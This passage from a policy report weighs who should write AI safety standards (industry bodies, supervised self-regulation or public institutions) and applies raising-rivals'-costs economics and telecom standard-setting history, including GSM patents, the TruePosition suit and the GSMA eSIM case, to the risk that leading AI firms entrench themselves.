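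Khan accepts that the government lacks access to the models and people who know how to test them, but argues that it could acquire both. It already has classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers that the companies cannot replicate. On this view, letting the companies help write the tests saves time but is not necessary. With only about five leading labs to examine, a government-run assessment could even be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

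Expertise also justifies a role for companies in some tasks more than in others. An engineer who has trained a model probably knows best how to test whether it can design a pathogen, but that knowledge doesn't settle how much risk the public should accept or how much a startup should have to pay to comply.

### Who gets the first draft

The leaders agree in writing that the public should make the final decisions. OpenAI's blueprint says that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules", and Amodei, in the essay that Stanton reports on, says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The leaders disagree with each other, and with other large companies, about how much power to give the government. The table draws on the comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues, with details from Khan and Google.

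| Company | Who would examine new models | Could the examiner or the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A government agency, or private organizations that the government licenses | Yes |
| OpenAI | The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No; the developer may also go ahead if the center misses its deadline |
| Google | Independent auditors, under an industry-funded body with a federal supervisor | Not at first; developers vouch for their own compliance before release |
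| Microsoft (2023) | A new licensing agency | Yes |
| Meta | Nobody before release, though the government would get partly trained models and technical staff | No |

The final say over a standard matters less if whoever writes the first draft determines most of the content. Khan warns that policymakers without capacity of their own will merely ratify the companies' proposals. Supporters of common standards therefore disagree mainly about who should write the first draft.

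### The case for letting the industry write the rules

A few supporters of common standards would let the companies write them alone. City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, argues that self-regulation "offers the best prospect for sensible measures", because important technologies always become political and nobody has found another way to calm the anxiety about them. SAFA would begin roughly as self-regulation, although the three companies planning it had first asked for some federal role.

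Most supporters of common standards want a government supervisor. Thomas would have Congress require every company above certain thresholds for computing power, revenue and research spending to join a self-regulatory organization, whose rules a federal agency would have to approve. He also gives the fullest answer to the objection that common standards would entrench the leading companies.

He first argues that the cost of compliance is "not a meaningful moat", because developing one of the strongest models already takes billions of dollars in computing power. This is convincing for a company that can afford the computing power, but less so for a low-cost competitor like Moonshot. The argument does not hold for open-weight developers if the standard requires safeguards that they cannot provide at any price.

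Thomas also argues that companies can capture any system of regulation, including the present one, in which they influence policy through private lobbying. A supervised body would at least have to propose its rules in public, so a startup or its investors could object before the rules took effect. But his design gives each member company a seat on the board. A developer just below the limits would have no seat, though it may have to obey the rules a year later. He concedes that a body with perhaps a dozen very powerful members would need strong independent directors and a supervisor willing to step in.

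The protection Thomas describes comes mostly from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that FINRA's self-regulation works only because of this oversight, and that SAFA has no equivalent overseer and is unlikely to get one. Thomas's essay is therefore a poor defense of SAFA as it has been reported, and if anything shows that SAFA lacks the supervisor it would need.

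### The case for public leadership

Other supporters of common standards think the companies should not be in charge of writing them, even under supervision. The most persistent is Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama. Wheeler writes in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "power does not regulate itself." He wants the rules written by democratic institutions that answer to the public, and he complains in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the White House accord lets the companies define their own oversight.

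Wheeler does not want civil servants to invent the tests on their own. The 2024 Brookings article he co-wrote said that policymakers should encourage "those who know the most" to set standards, and it cited FINRA as a useful example. But it also called for enforcement, a supervised process that includes civil society, and a government that oversees practices more than it dictates them. Wheeler differs from Thomas less than the rhetoric suggests, mainly over who convenes the discussion and whether people outside the industry take part from the start.

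Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, want stricter limits on industry funding. Neutral, non-industry funders would pay for the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean, so that AI companies' money has no influence on them. The companies would instead pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public would examine the models. Like Gomez, they cite the credit-rating agencies as a warning, but their concern is that the agencies took fees from the issuers they rated. They also doubt that allies in Europe and Asia would accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. Such a refusal would spoil Google's hope that one approval could open many markets.

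Under this proposal, independent institutions would write the tests rather than the government, though intelligence agencies would share what they know about threats. "Public" here means independent of the industry and answerable to outsiders, so a public body need not be a federal agency.

Steele (2026), in an article for the Roosevelt Institute on the lessons of financial crises, would allow self-regulatory bodies a narrow role under public oversight. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want legislation and seats for civil society. Austin adds the democratic argument that a handful of executives and officials are settling the matter in private, although 86 percent of Americans in one poll supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. The poll does not show whom Americans would trust to write the standards.

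This camp responds to the charge of entrenchment by proposing that standards be written by someone independent of the companies that could profit from them. An independent author has less reason to pick the safeguards that Google already uses, and may notice that an open-weight developer could reach the same level of safety in another way. But independence does not make audits cheaper, and companies would find a public rule harder to escape than a private one. Khan also warns that any body that keeps updating its own standards is open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it", which will usually be one of the leading companies.

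The present US government is not a neutral author of standards either. Austin quotes a Federal Trade Commission official who said the country must win the AI race "absolutely", and describes how President Trump threatened to use criminal and regulatory power against companies that tried to slow down. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a release, but only through a defined process that prevents arbitrary and secretive decisions. There may be no new law for some time. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to regulate AI, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected the administration to veto whatever they pass.

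Another commentary from Brookings suggests that the two camps could find common ground. It calls Hassabis's appeal to the G7 leaders for a standards body "obviously self-serving", but says such standards could still serve the public if properly implemented.

### Who gains if there is no common standard

Both camps can answer the charge of entrenchment by pointing out that having no common standard also favors some companies. The most obvious beneficiary is a developer that saves money on testing while others bear the risk. Meta would also gain. It rejects review before release and says that delaying a model "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead.

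The leading companies may also benefit from a lack of published rules. When the government restricted or delayed two new models in the summer of 2026, the companies concerned could send their chief executives to Washington to argue their case. A startup in the same position might not know whom to call. Thomas's point about private lobbying applies here, since companies with access to officials have an advantage when there are no published rules.

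So critics cannot treat the absence of a standard as neutral. But a standard written by the leading companies would not necessarily be better for smaller developers. Smaller developers might do best under a law like California's, which exempts most of them and does not prescribe specific tests, even if the public would be less safe.

### The questions in dispute

The supporters and their critics disagree about values, but much of the argument turns on five questions that evidence can help to answer:

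1. **Does the strategy pay?** A company that supports a costly standard has to meet it too. Thomas thinks that the costs are trivial beside the price of computing power, while the R Street Institute expects them to move sales from small firms to large ones.
2. **Have established firms done this in other industries?** Gomez offers the rating agencies as proof. Thomas points to the more than 3,000 brokerage firms that compete fiercely under FINRA's rules.
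3. **Whom do the AI rules burden?** The answer depends on where the thresholds lie, how they change, and what compliance costs a developer that has just crossed one.
4. **What can courts stop?** Judges may treat a private body that excludes a competitor differently from companies that persuade a legislature to do it for them.
5. **Which procedures work?** Independent directors, public comment and outside funding all sound sensible, but a standard can go through all of them and still suit the firms that first proposed it.

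## When a rule that binds everyone favours the firms that wrote it

A costly standard can be profitable for the leading companies if it hurts their competitors more and the competitors' customers switch to the leaders. Economists have studied the conditions for this since the 1960s, when one of them examined a lawsuit about coal mines in Tennessee.

### The small mines and the union wage

The trustees of a miners' welfare fund sued Phillips Brothers, a small coal company, for about $56,000 in contributions it owed under a national wage agreement. The company replied with an antitrust claim. According to the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Lewis v. Pennington* (1968), it alleged that the miners' union and the large mines blamed overproduction for the industry's troubles and had agreed to solve it by eliminating the smaller operators. Under the alleged agreement, the union would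 stop opposing mechanization and even help to finance it. Wages would rise as mechanization increased productivity, and every mine would have to pay the higher wage, whether or not it had mechanized.

Williamson (1968), in *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry*, explained why large mines might want to pay their workers more. They relied on machinery while small mines relied on labor, so the same wage increase raised the small mines' cost per ton by more. Suppose labor costs $1 a ton at a large mine and $3 at a small one. A 20 percent raise then costs the large mine 20 cents a ton and the small mine 60 cents. If the small mines have to charge 60 cents more to stay in business, the large mines can do the same and earn an extra 40 cents a ton.

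It is less clear whether the large mines planned this. A jury believed Phillips Brothers, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the verdict in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), partly because the jury had counted lobbying as evidence of a conspiracy (the case is one source of petitioning immunity). At the second trial the judge found no "clear proof" of a conspiracy, and the company lost. Another small producer won a similar claim. In *South-East Coal Company v. Consolidation Coal Company* (1970), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld its award of $2.4 million, which the law tripled to $7.2 million.

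A union that raised wages everywhere for its own reasons would have hurt the labor-intensive mines just as much, because they used more labor than their competitors. In AI, a duty to monitor users would also affect firms unevenly, since open-weight developers cannot meet it. But *A strategic approach to wage rates as barrier to entry*, a later paper that recasts Williamson's argument in game theory, shows that high wages can deter newcomers even if they use the same technology as established firms.

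### When a stricter rule pays

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) turned the idea into a general model. It compared the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors go bankrupt and then raises its prices. That firm loses money at once and may never get it back. A firm that raises its rivals' costs needs no large cash reserve and can profit immediately, even if no rival closes, because a rival with higher costs produces less. Salop and Scheffman's example is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator".

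Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small rivals, each too small to affect the market price. The small rivals keep producing as long as the price covers the cost of one more unit. At a price *p*, customers buy a total of D(*p*) units and the rivals supply S(*p*, *a*) of them, where *a* stands for the strictness of the rule. The dominant firm sells the remainder, *x* = D(*p*) − S(*p*, *a*). If its total cost is C(*x*, *a*), its profit is

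*p* × *x* − C(*x*, *a*).

Now suppose the rule becomes slightly stricter while the price stays the same. Customers still want as many units as before, but the rivals supply fewer, so the dominant firm sells the difference. On each of those units it earns the price minus the cost of producing one more. It also has to pay its own share of the compliance cost. The stricter rule therefore pays if

**profit margin per unit × units that rivals give up > the dominant firm's own added cost.**

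The firm could also change its price afterwards, but if it was already charging the most profitable price, a small adjustment would add very little profit.

Salop and Scheffman state the same condition in terms of prices. The rule has to raise the price at which the dominant firm can sell its old output by more than it raises that firm's average cost. The size of the price increase depends on the rivals' market share and on how strongly customers and rivals respond to price. Suppose the rivals have half the market, and a 1 percent higher price makes customers buy 1 percent less and rivals supply 2 percent more. In the model, a rule that adds $10 to the rivals' cost per unit then raises the price by $5, and the dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than $5 to its own cost per unit. If the rivals have only a tenth of the market, the price rises by $1.67. So a firm with nearly all the customers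 gains little from raising its rivals' costs, unless it expects those rivals to grow.

*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986), a later version of the model, explicitly treats the rule as a regulation that the dominant firm can influence. The market price usually rises but can fall, and small rivals sometimes earn higher profits even though the rule raises their costs, because the price may rise by more than their average cost. A smaller AI developer that can just afford the required tests might therefore welcome a rule that keeps out new competitors.

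### Fixed costs and per-unit costs

So far the rule has raised the cost of each unit, the way a filter that scans every conversation adds a little to the cost of each answer. But many safety costs are fixed. An annual audit, for example, costs the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a million.

Firms set prices based on what one more sale would cost them, so a per-unit cost tends to raise prices at once. An audit is different because a developer has to pay for it whether or not it wins another customer, so it will ignore that cost when deciding whether to offer a discount. Suppose the developer makes a profit of $60 million a year before a new audit requirement. If the audit costs $40 million a year, the owners lose most of their profit, but the developer can stay open and charge the same prices, and the leaders gain nothing. If the audit costs $70 million a year, the developer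 eventually closes and its customers have to go somewhere else.

Fixed costs are better at keeping newcomers out. *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (Krattenmaker and Salop, 1986) points out that a firm outside a market can avoid even the fixed costs by staying out, so it counts all of them when deciding whether to enter. An investor would likewise count the cost of the audit before backing a new AI company. The paper adds that an existing rival may respond to higher fixed costs by making a worse product. A developer that pays for its audit out of its next model's training budget may stay in business but lose customers.

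Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that most of the early theory concerned costs that vary with output. For AI, fixed costs may matter more. Vipra and Korinek (2023) observe in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that a large model is expensive to train but cheap to run, so its average cost falls as the number of customers grows. An audit adds another fixed cost, which increases this advantage of size. Vipra and Korinek expected only one or a few companies to make the very best models in any case, with intense competition a little way behind. If they are right, a fixed compliance cost would most harm the developers just behind the leaders, where customers now have the most choice.

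### A worked example

In this invented example, prices stay constant. A rule costs a leading company $50 million a year and drives out smaller developers with combined sales of $400 million a year. The leader's profit margin on additional sales is 50 percent, so it would earn another $200 million a year if it captured all of the smaller developers' sales. It gains overall if it captures more than $100 million of them, or over 25 percent.

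If three equal leaders each pay $50 million, the rule costs them $150 million in total. Together, they have to capture over 75 percent of the lost sales before they gain anything.

| Share of the lost sales captured | One leader that faces only small rivals | Three leaders combined |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0 | −$100 million |
| 50% | +$50 million | −$50 million |
| 75% | +$100 million | $0 |
| 100% | +$150 million | +$50 million |

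Capturing 75 percent would not be easy. Some customers of the closed firms would choose a developer that the rule exempts, some would run an open-weight model on their own computers, and others would do without. Raising rivals' costs is a much less attractive strategy in a market with several leaders than in the model with one dominant firm.

Two changes to the assumptions make it more attractive again. The first is a lower added cost, which includes only what the leader would not have spent anyway. A leader that already runs most of the required tests might pay an extra $5 million. At that figure, one leader needs 2.5 percent of the lost sales and three need 7.5 percent. A standard that writes the leaders' present practice into law is therefore more likely to be profitable for them than one that makes them do something new. Its profitability depends on how the additional cost compares with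 the sales at stake, much more than on the total cost.

The other change is to let prices rise. If a leader with sales of $10 billion a year raised its prices by 1 percent and kept nearly all its customers, it would gain $100 million, twice the cost of the rule. But it would lose customers if the other leaders did not raise their prices too, so three leaders that still compete hard with each other cannot count on this gain.

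### Why the leaders may disagree

Even when a rule would benefit the leaders as a group, each may prefer to let someone else do the work. Suppose the three leaders in the example capture all of the lost sales, but drafting the rule and lobbying for it cost another $30 million. Each leader gains about $17 million from the rule, so paying the $30 million is worthwhile only if they share it.

A joint standards body is one way to share the expense. In that respect, SAFA would make it easier for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pursue common interests, including harmless ones.

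The benefits may also be uneven. Suppose the leaders capture 90 percent of the lost sales, but one gets $240 million because its product suits these customers best, while the other two get $60 million each. After compliance costs, the first leader makes $70 million. The other two lose $20 million each and should oppose the rule. Such differences could help explain why the leaders have backed different laws, but so could differences in how they see the risks.

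A leading company may also oppose a strict rule because the expense and delay would affect its competition with other leaders, which matters more to it than competition from a few small firms. If a rule delays every new model by two months, the company with the best model keeps its lead for two months longer. A company about to overtake it may well argue against the rule, even if both could easily afford the tests.

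### From injured rivals to injured customers

A rule can ruin a small firm without harming customers. Krattenmaker and Salop proposed a two-step antitrust test to distinguish harm to competitors from harm to customers. One first asks whether the conduct "unavoidably and significantly" raises competitors' costs. If it does, one asks whether those higher costs give the firm responsible the power to raise its price above the competitive level.

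They illustrate the test with a maker of wooden matches that persuades two suppliers not to sell paper clips to one of its rivals. The rival can buy paper clips elsewhere or use staples. Even if its costs rose, 23 other companies would still make wooden matches and customers could buy paper ones, so nobody would gain any power over the price. Alcoa, once the only American aluminum producer, was in a much stronger position. *Exclusion and Antitrust*, a shorter account of the theory, describes the allegation that Alcoa contracted with electric utilities to withhold power from rival producers. An aluminum company can't operate without electricity, and no other producer was ready to take the rivals' place.

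Krattenmaker and Salop wrote about contracts with suppliers, so applying their test to a safety standard stretches it a little. But they recognized that companies can use government processes to exclude rivals, and that doing so may raise the companies' own production costs. They thought such a strategy was more likely to be profitable the more it raised rivals' costs relative to the company's own.

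For AI, the first step depends on whether a developer can avoid the increase in its costs. It may be able to do so by staying below the threshold, sharing the cost of testing with others or meeting the standard more cheaply. An open-weight developer that must monitor its users cannot avoid the rule.

The second step depends on which companies remain. If one small developer closes and several strong companies still compete for its customers, prices should hardly change. But a standard could remove competition for some users while preserving it for most. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers, for example, may need an open-weight model, and three competing closed models would not replace it.

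### What the critics of the theory say

The theory met resistance from scholars who thought courts had spent too long protecting inefficient companies from competition. Wesley Liebeler argued in a 1987 reply to Krattenmaker and Salop that they had neglected gains in efficiency. Companies often put their rivals at a disadvantage by doing something useful. A manufacturer that signs a long contract with the best supplier leaves its rivals with worse ones, but it may also make a cheaper product. If judges punish companies whenever rivals' costs go up, customers may lose these benefits.

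Krattenmaker and Salop answer that their second step already protects most such arrangements, and they expect few claims to pass both steps. They would also consider very large efficiency gains, but only if the part of the agreement that excludes rivals produces them. If a company could get the same saving from the long contract without forbidding the supplier to sell to anyone else, the saving does not justify the prohibition.

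Another objection is that rivals can defend themselves. They can outbid the dominant firm for a scarce input or find a substitute, making a strategy that looked profitable fail. Krattenmaker and Salop reply that a firm hoping for monopoly profits can often afford to pay more than rivals who would earn only competitive ones. Salop and Scheffman concede that their models leave out such countermoves. This is a weakness when applying the theory to AI rules, because the firms that a standard threatens can lobby too. The companies that signed the July letter on open-weight models were doing so, and some, such as Nvidia, are as rich as any of the leading AI companies.

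The theory is also hard to quantify, and its predictions depend heavily on the numbers. In an invented example from Krattenmaker and Salop, a retailer pays $650 to exclude a competitor and can then charge $45 more for each of the ten appliances it sells. The extra $450 leaves it $200 worse off. With a different market share or a different customer response to higher prices, the same strategy would be profitable. They note that exclusion can be profitable at a modest market share and unprofitable for a firm with almost the whole market. Nobody outside the AI companies has good figures for their margins on additional sales or for where customers would go if a competitor closed. The theory therefore can't show that the leaders' standards would be profitable for them, though it does show which facts to look for.

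### When the rule prevents a greater harm

A safety standard could meet all these criteria for harm, by driving out smaller developers, raising prices and increasing the leading companies' profits, and still leave the public better off than it would be without it.

Salop and Scheffman's calculation of social welfare includes a term for effects outside the market in question, which they expected to be small for a regulation that concerns only that market. For a rule meant to stop people from making biological weapons, those effects are the purpose. Suppose the rule costs society $400 million a year through compliance, higher prices and the loss of useful products. It is well worth having if it prevents $1 billion of expected damage a year, but not if it prevents only $100 million. Experts' estimates of the probability of a disaster differ by far more than a factor of ten.

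Customers may also value a safer product. The 1983 paper allows for conduct that increases demand, in which case buyers can benefit even at a higher price.

The loss of competitors could itself improve or worsen safety. Vipra and Korinek suggest that it may ease the pressure to release models quickly, but may also leave much of the economy exposed to the flaws of one or two models.

Comparing a standard with no standard can make a rule that shuts out competitors unnecessarily look good. In the example, a rule that prevents $1 billion of damage at a cost of $400 million passes that comparison easily. But if a differently worded rule would prevent the same damage for $150 million, because it lets open-weight developers remove dangerous knowledge before release instead of monitoring users afterwards, the first rule wastes $250 million a year. Krattenmaker and Salop's treatment of efficiency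 leads to the same question of whether the clause that shuts a competitor out is also the one that makes the product safer.

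## Telecom: how equipment makers and carriers shaped mobile standards

Mobile telephony is a good test of the theory because companies there have written common rules in committees for more than thirty years and left records of who proposed what. A phone designed in South Korea has to work on a network built by a Swedish company, so manufacturers and carriers (the companies that sell phone service) must agree on thousands of technical details before they can sell anything. A company that gets its own design into the standard has a head start on its competitors and may also be able to charge them for using it.

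### How engineers write a mobile standard

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) developed GSM, the digital mobile system that spread from Europe to much of the world in the 1990s. In 1998 ETSI and counterparts from Japan, China, South Korea and the United States set up the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) to write the standard for 3G networks. 3GPP later wrote the 4G standard, LTE, and then 5G.

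Any company that belongs to one of the founding organizations can join 3GPP. To add a feature, it first needs three other members to support the proposal. A working group of engineers then drafts the text, and a higher group approves it. After that, anyone who wants to change the text must file a formal change request. The groups aim for consensus, but if they vote, a proposal needs 71 percent of the votes cast. *Clubs and Standards* (Leiponen, 2005) counted 338 members in August 2000, but only 250 after removing the regional subsidiaries of multinationals, so some large companies may have had several votes.

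Much of the money is in essential patents. A patent is essential if nobody can build a product that meets the standard without using it. Its owner could in principle keep a competitor out of the market, so standards organizations ask owners to promise licenses on "reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms". Nobody has settled what that means in practice. By mid-2005, ETSI's database held 837 declarations of essential US patents for 3GPP's third-generation system, from only 18 companies.

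### The patents inside GSM

Before GSM, telecom companies mostly licensed patents to each other for little or nothing under gentlemen's agreements. European manufacturers did not consider patenting an important part of their strategy then, but the American company Motorola did.

Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen built a database of GSM's essential patents from patent statistics and manufacturers' declarations to ETSI for *Intellectual Property Rights, Strategic Technology Agreements and Market Structure* (working paper 2000, journal version 2002). GSM's designers had paid a lot of attention to patents, mainly because they feared that a single owner could block the whole standard. The finished standard still contained many essential patents.

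Several patent owners can shut out a newcomer as effectively as one can. Suppose five manufacturers each own essential patents. They can license their patents to each other, an arrangement called cross-licensing, and pay little or no cash. A sixth manufacturer with no patents to exchange must pay all five, which raises its costs while hardly adding to theirs. If any of the five refuses to license its patents, the sixth cannot sell a compatible phone.

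Something like this happened in Europe. According to Leiponen's summary of the published study, Motorola used its patents to essentially block Japanese equipment suppliers from the European GSM market in the early 1990s, with help from its alliance partners Nokia, Ericsson, Alcatel and Siemens. Motorola, Nokia, Ericsson and Alcatel were still among the leading suppliers in 2000.

Patents were probably not the only thing that kept Japanese manufacturers out of the GSM market. Japan had adopted a different standard at home, so its manufacturers had less practice with GSM, and the European companies had helped design it. The exclusion didn't last. When Nokia and Ericsson wanted a worldwide third-generation standard in the mid-1990s, they allied with the Japanese carrier NTT DoCoMo, and by 2000 several Japanese companies held chair or vice-chair posts in 3GPP. Leiponen thinks 3GPP's licensing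 rules should prevent a repeat of Motorola's strategy, though the companies with the strongest patents may still dominate the negotiations.

### Patents filed just before the meeting

If essential patents are so valuable, companies have a reason to get their patents into the standard whether or not it needs them. In *Just-in-time patents and the development of standards*, Kang and Bekkers (2015) found that many companies apply for patents of low technical merit shortly before a standards meeting, then send the inventors to the meeting to negotiate the inventions into the standard.

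*Just-in-Time Inventions and the Development of Standards* (2013), a working paper by Kang and Bekkers, covers the first 77 meetings on the third- and fourth-generation mobile standards, held over more than 12 years. Kang and Bekkers identified the patents of the 939 people who attended and added those of people who did not attend, for a total of over 14,000 patents. Applications for patents that their owners later declared essential to the standards were much more frequent during or just before the meetings than at other times.

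The timing alone proves little, because in Europe an inventor who describes an idea in public before applying for a patent usually loses the right to one. An engineer with a brilliant idea would therefore also file the week before presenting it. It is more damaging that the patents filed around meetings had considerably lower technical merit than the others. Kang and Bekkers conclude that these patents benefit only their owners and may raise prices, discourage entry and make the standard needlessly complicated.

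The practice was most common among companies that both developed technology and sold products based on it, and among the champions of the previous standard. So companies that had succeeded in one generation of standards used the committee to strengthen their position in the next.

### Influence before the meeting starts

A company can also shape a standard without any patents. Leiponen found that only 58 of 3GPP's more than 300 members supported any of the new features proposed in 2000. Ericsson joined 39 of the coalitions supporting these features, Motorola 34, Siemens 32 and Nokia 30, while the fifteenth most active company joined eight. The same companies tended to run the meetings. Nokia held eight of the roughly fifty chair and vice-chair posts, Motorola five and Ericsson four.

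These numbers are less worrying than they look. Many members attend to learn where the technology is going and care little which solution wins, as long as one does. Some less prominent companies could also have influence. Anite and Setcom, neither of which was among the fifteen busiest supporters of new features, each filed over a hundred change requests of its own in 2001 and 2002, compared with Ericsson's 364.

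Still, the best technology does not necessarily become the standard. Leiponen cites a 1990 study by Weiss and Sirbu of how committees choose between competing designs. A design was more likely to be chosen if its sponsors were large and submitted many technical contributions, but technical superiority had no significant effect.

Leiponen focused mainly on what companies did outside the committee. While 3GPP was writing its standard, its leading members were also founding dozens of smaller groups in which a few companies could agree on a proposal before anyone else saw it. Motorola belonged to at least 35 industry organizations in 2002. Taking part in just one can cost millions of dollars a year in fees, travel and staff, and smaller suppliers and carriers objected to the new groups because they could not spare people for dozens of them. By the time a proposal reached 3GPP, it might be so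 far along that opponents had little hope of changing it.

Companies with many connections of this kind were more influential in 3GPP, even after Leiponen allowed for their size and patents. But that comparison looked at only one period, and influential companies may simply be invited to join more consortia. *Competing Through Cooperation* (Leiponen, 2008) therefore followed companies over time and used outside events that changed their connections, including a merger of consortia and the entry of Asian companies. Connections to other committee members through consortia increased a company's contributions to new specifications. This is good evidence that consortia matter, although a company that contributes more text to a specification does not necessarily get one that hurts its rivals.

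### TruePosition and the technology that missed two releases

In July 2011 TruePosition, a small subsidiary of Liberty Media, went to court over a standard that left out its product. The company sold equipment that helps carriers locate people who call 911, the US emergency number. Its method, U-TDOA, uses receivers in the network to compare when a phone's signal arrives at different places. In a rival method, OTDOA, the phone compares signals from several base stations.

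U-TDOA had been part of the earlier GSM and third-generation standards. According to a case summary by the legal site Midpage, TruePosition alleged that Ericsson, Qualcomm and Alcatel-Lucent had conspired to keep U-TDOA out of Releases 9 and 10 of LTE, the fourth-generation standard, while promoting OTDOA. It said they did this through their control of committee chairs. TruePosition's receivers have to work with base stations made by companies like Ericsson, so the company could not easily sell U-TDOA for LTE networks until 3GPP had specified how the two connect.

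Judge Robert Kelly dismissed the complaint in January 2012 because, Courthouse News reported, TruePosition had not shown that the companies conspired rather than decided independently. The two are hard to tell apart in a standards committee, where competitors are supposed to meet and agree. Without any agreement, three companies might each have preferred OTDOA because it spares carriers the cost of extra receivers, or because it suited their own products.

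TruePosition rewrote its complaint, and in August 2012 Kelly let it proceed. He called the conspiracy allegations "plausible when viewed in context and as a whole", according to the Benton Institute's *Three firms must defend mobile phone suit*. Cablefax (2012) quotes him as adding that he did not have to find them "probable" at this stage.

In July 2014, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania permanently dismissed the claims against 3GPP in *TruePosition, Inc. v. LM Ericsson Telephone Company*, at the joint request of 3GPP and TruePosition. TruePosition also settled with Ericsson. Evertiq's *TruePosition and Ericsson settle antitrust litigation* reports that Ericsson paid nothing and TruePosition withdrew its allegations of wrongdoing against it. TruePosition's chief executive said the lawsuit had achieved its main aim because 3GPP had fully standardized U-TDOA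 for LTE by June 2014.

The settlement leaves open whether Ericsson had conspired with anyone, but the case shows how much a delay can harm a small company. TruePosition got its technology into the standard about three years after it sued, but carriers had been building LTE networks all that time. A less patient company, or one without a rich parent to pay its lawyers, might have given up.

### How carriers wrote the rules for the eSIM

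The clearest evidence that established companies controlled a standard for their own benefit comes from the eSIM standard, which carriers wrote through the GSMA, a trade association of more than 750 mobile carriers and over 350 other companies. An eSIM is a SIM card built into the phone. It threatened to make carriers compete harder for customers, because a customer can switch carriers by downloading a new profile instead of buying a new card.

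The US Justice Department investigated how the GSMA set the eSIM standard. In November 2019 the department's antitrust chief, Makan Delrahim, called the process "deeply flawed" in *GSMA Business Review Letter Request* (2019). A committee of carriers first decided what the eSIM had to do. A second committee, which included phone makers, worked out the technical details. All participants then voted, and a simple majority was enough to approve the result, but another committee of carriers made the final decision. When a US carrier worried about the phone makers' influence, a GSMA executive replied, "we will always support members first."

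The resulting standard contained several rules that protected the carriers. Every compliant phone had to let a carrier lock it to its own network. Phones could not switch automatically to a cheaper or stronger network without asking the user each time, a rule that Delrahim thought would block at least one carrier's new service. Phones also could not use two carriers' profiles at once. This faced technical obstacles, but the ban also removed the incentive to overcome them. Another GSMA executive boasted that very few of the constraints the phone makers had accepted would have survived "in any other forum".

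The GSMA started writing its own standard after talks at ETSI stalled. The North American carriers wanted a more durable lock but lost the vote on making it mandatory. They then started a separate process in their regional group, with no phone makers present, to make it mandatory in North America.

No law required phone makers to follow the GSMA's eSIM standard, but the carriers' joint control of certification and sales made it effectively compulsory. Carriers sold the vast majority of smartphones in the United States, and they controlled the PTCRB, a certification organization that tested phones against the standard. Until the Justice Department objected, the PTCRB also required its member carriers to agree not to distribute phones it had not certified.

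The GSMA responded with a new procedure, known as AA.35. Its main changes concern who takes part and how they vote:

- All members can join the group that writes a standard, and carriers can hold only one of its two leadership posts.
- If that group cannot reach consensus, a proposal needs 71 percent of the vote.
- A separate group then approves the standard, which requires a majority of the carriers and a majority of the other members.
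- Members who vote no must explain why, and an independent panel hears appeals about any part of the process.
- Only the approving group can change the procedure, again with both majorities.

Carriers made up about 68 percent of the GSMA's membership, so if every member had voted, they could have won a simple majority without any phone makers but would have fallen just short of a 71 percent threshold. Requiring separate majorities of carriers and phone makers is a stronger protection, because however many carriers join, they can't outvote the phone makers.

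The department said it had no present intention to challenge the new procedure. The GSMA took this as proof that it had not broken the law, but Delrahim's letter did not go that far. He reserved the right to sue, promised to watch whether the next version of the standard kept the locking rules, and warned that carriers could still make agreements outside the committee. He was also judging the procedure before anyone had used it, so the letter shows what an antitrust authority considered fair, but not whether the procedure worked.

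### Who may decide in Europe

When the European Commission wants a technical standard to support a law, it can ask ETSI, CEN or CENELEC to write it. Since July 9, 2023, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022) has allowed only the national standards bodies to accept or refuse the Commission's request, approve new work items that the request requires, and adopt, revise or withdraw the finished standard.

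The regulation requires these decisions to take account of the Union's interests, values and policy objectives. Bauer, Erixon and colleagues (2023), at the think tank ECIPE, say more bluntly that the EU made the change because it believed the process favored multinationals from outside Europe. They think the change is a mistake and warn that the EU "risks killing the goose that lays the golden egg."

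The change also affects CEN and CENELEC. *The new EU Reg. 2022/2480 and its impact* (CEN and CENELEC, 2023) explains that both wrote it into their own rules. But the change matters most at ETSI, where companies are themselves members.

The reform offers smaller companies limited protection. It takes the three decisions away from every company, European or foreign, so a small supplier loses its say along with Ericsson and Qualcomm. Companies can also still help write the drafts. If Leiponen is right that much of the bargaining is over before the formal process begins, a national body that votes at the end may have little left to decide.

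### Falling prices and new suppliers

Even so, mobile phones did not become an expensive business run by the same few companies. Galetovic, Haber and Levine (2015), in *An Empirical Examination of Patent Hold-up*, tested the theory that owners of essential patents overcharge once an industry has committed itself to a standard. The theory predicts that quality-adjusted prices will fall more slowly in industries that depend on essential patents than in similar industries that don't, and that innovation will speed up after courts reduce the patent owners' power. Neither prediction came true, and prices in the industries that depend on essential patents fell unusually fast.

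*The Fallacies of Patent-Holdup Theory* (Galetovic and Haber, 2017) argues that the theory confuses a patent owner who exploits someone else's earlier investment with an ordinary monopolist who sets a high price. *Patent Holdout Explains Why Patent Holdup Is Still on the Table* (Padilla, 2022) argues that the evidence from the mobile industry should have ended the debate.

It should make one skeptical of claims that essential patents ruined the market for phones, but it doesn't show that the standards process was fair. Phones contain chips and screens that were getting cheaper and better anyway, and prices might have fallen faster with more competitors.

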